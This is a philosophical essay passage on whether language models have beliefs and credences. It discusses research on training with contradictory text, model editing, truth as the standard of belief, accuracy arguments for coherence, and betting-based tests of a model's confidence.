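### Training a model on text with known contradictions

Ordinary training text contains an unknown amount of contradiction, so when a model gives incoherent numbers, we can't tell whether it reasoned badly or accurately reproduced contradictions in its sources. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, tried to separate these explanations by training a small model from scratch on text they had generated. They wrote simple sentences, some of them conflicting, about people, places and other subjects from the database Wikidata. They also built in connections between facts, so that someone who studied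 at a school of architecture, for instance, was more likely to be an architect. Then they fitted an exact statistical model to the same sentences to calculate how probable each claim was given the text. They could compare these probabilities with the language model's token probabilities.

Hofweber and colleagues, summarising this work, report that the model's probabilities appeared to track the amount of incoherence in the training text. They take this largely as a sign that standards of rationality affect models. But the result is also what we would expect if the probabilities are predictions of what a writer would say, since a good predictor of contradictory text should reproduce its contradictions.

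The model did much worse when the researchers gave it a new fact by editing, which means changing the network's parameters to make a certain sentence probable. If an edit changes where someone studied, the probabilities for that person's occupation should change too. The token probabilities for such related claims consistently differed from the exact ones. Hase and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The editing method may be poor, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be modelling its training text instead of trying to be consistent. They also doubt that a few steps of training on one sentence should resemble learning a fact, because nothing in pretraining teaches a model to revise its beliefs when the world changes.

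### Must a belief aim at the truth?

Hofweber and colleagues think that a base model has no beliefs, even if it represents the world in detail. They argue that a mental state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, your belief is defective, even if it gives you more confidence in the kitchen. There is nothing wrong with just imagining that you are.

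Pretraining shapes a network's internal states only for predicting text. If a simple but false picture of the world predicts the training texts better than an accurate one would, then by the standard of pretraining nothing is wrong with the false picture. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that none of a base model's states have truth as their standard, so none are beliefs. They call such a model *arational* rather than irrational, because the rules of rationality don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster.

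If developers reward truthful answers during post-training, the training favours internal states that help the model give true answers, and these states may then count as beliefs. A model might also acquire beliefs through a camera, or through training on texts that its developers chose because they were true. Texts that were true only by luck wouldn't be enough, because whether a state counts as a belief depends on what it is for.

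Once truth is the standard, there is an argument for coherence that doesn't involve betting. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth whatever the facts are. For the pair 0.82 and 0.30, the coherent pair 0.76 and 0.24 does this. The table adds up the squared distances from the truth:

| | 0.82 and 0.30 | 0.76 and 0.24 |
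|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital | 0.122 | 0.115 |
| Canberra is not the capital | 1.162 | 1.155 |

Anyone who wants accurate credences therefore has a reason to switch to the coherent pair, but this reason does not apply to someone who only wants to predict two separate texts.

### Does predicting text rule out belief?

Replying to earlier sceptics, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a model that only predicts text could still have beliefs, because tracking the truth can help with prediction. Similarly, an investor who cares only about profit has beliefs about companies. Their reply also bears on the argument that token probabilities aren't credences because they only predict what a writer would say.

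Hofweber and colleagues accept that accurate representations can be useful for prediction, but say that they are still correct because they are useful, not because they are true. This doesn't seem to follow. Evolution selected human brains for reproductive success, so if the goal of the process that produced a state settled its standard of correctness, the correctness of human beliefs would also depend on whether they helped people reproduce rather than whether they were true.

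It seems better to ask how a model's internal state helps it predict text. An error in a state about Australia's capital is a fault if the state helps by matching the facts about Australia, but it may not be one if the state helps by matching what people write about Australia. A base model could have both kinds of state, and they would differ most on popular misconceptions. Whether a model has beliefs is then largely a question for experiments, as Levinstein and Herrmann say.

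Another proposed requirement is that a model must itself use a credence for it to count as the model's own. A person might learn to make good stock forecasts from the advice of an uncle who is bad at picking stocks. Those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he relies on his own forecasts when he buys. Similarly, an estimate that a classifier extracts from a model isn't the model's credence unless the model relies on that information as the uncle relies on his own forecasts.

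### Do raters reward truth or agreement?

The claim that post-training produces beliefs also has a problem. Raters who think Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward that answer, so the standard the model learns may be agreement with its raters rather than truth. Hofweber and colleagues raise this worry themselves and leave it open. They note that a camera has a similar limitation, because it shows only how things appear, and that philosophers have long raised the same worry about human senses.

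The comparison with human senses is fair, but the two cases differ in degree. People can often find out that a belief is false by acting on it, while a reward based on one rater's opinion never corrects that rater's mistakes. Rewards based on checked answers avoid much of this problem, as do penalties that compare stated probabilities with results, so it is most reasonable to say that training aims at truth when it uses these methods.

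If Hofweber and colleagues are right, base models, whose token probabilities are usually well calibrated, have no beliefs. Post-trained models may have beliefs, but training rewards push their token probabilities towards 1. The Minimal Assent Connection, which Hofweber and colleagues use to define credence in terms of token probabilities, is therefore least reliable for the models most likely to have credences.

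Hase and colleagues suggest that post-training may lead a model to express its credences in words instead of token probabilities, but they say that nobody can confirm this without an independent way to find out what the model knows.

### Mental states or summaries of choices

Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They give little weight to a model's own reports of confidence, because a model trained to imitate human language would produce such reports whether or not it had credences. A better argument is that credences might explain what models can do. For example, a model can explore a simulated environment through typed commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about what is where. But it might instead do this using statistical patterns in text.

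Researchers have also trained classifiers that use a model's internal states to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. The states therefore contain information about truth. Keeling and Street reply that a model could have this information without having beliefs, for instance if it had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements. And even a state that works like a belief might only sort statements into true and false, without representing a degree of confidence.

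Keeling and Street distinguish between a credence as a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour and a credence as a summary of someone's choices. The summary view is common in economics. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences among options with uncertain results meet certain conditions, exactly one set of credences fits them all. On this view, having a credence of 0.70 in Canberra roughly means choosing as though a ticket that pays one dollar if Canberra is correct were worth 70 cents. Keeling and Street think that researchers who talk about a model's confidence mean a mental state. These researchers rely on reports and sampled answers, not on patterns of choice, and they expect confidence to explain how a model works.

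What the Dutch-book results imply depends on whether credences are mental states or summaries of choices. Someone with incoherent mental states can still have credences, just not rational ones. But if a model's choices are incoherent, no set of credences can summarise all of them. Andrews and Sarkar didn't test the models' choices directly, because they treated stated probabilities as betting prices and never offered the models a bet.

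One could offer a model bets in separate conversations, selling it tickets at many different prices. Some tickets would pay $1 if Canberra is the capital of Australia, and others would pay $1 if it is not. If the model bought the first kind only below about 70 cents and the second only below about 30, however the offer was worded, a credence of 0.70 would summarise its choices well. The model might still answer "Canberra" with a token probability of 0.99 when asked for the capital.
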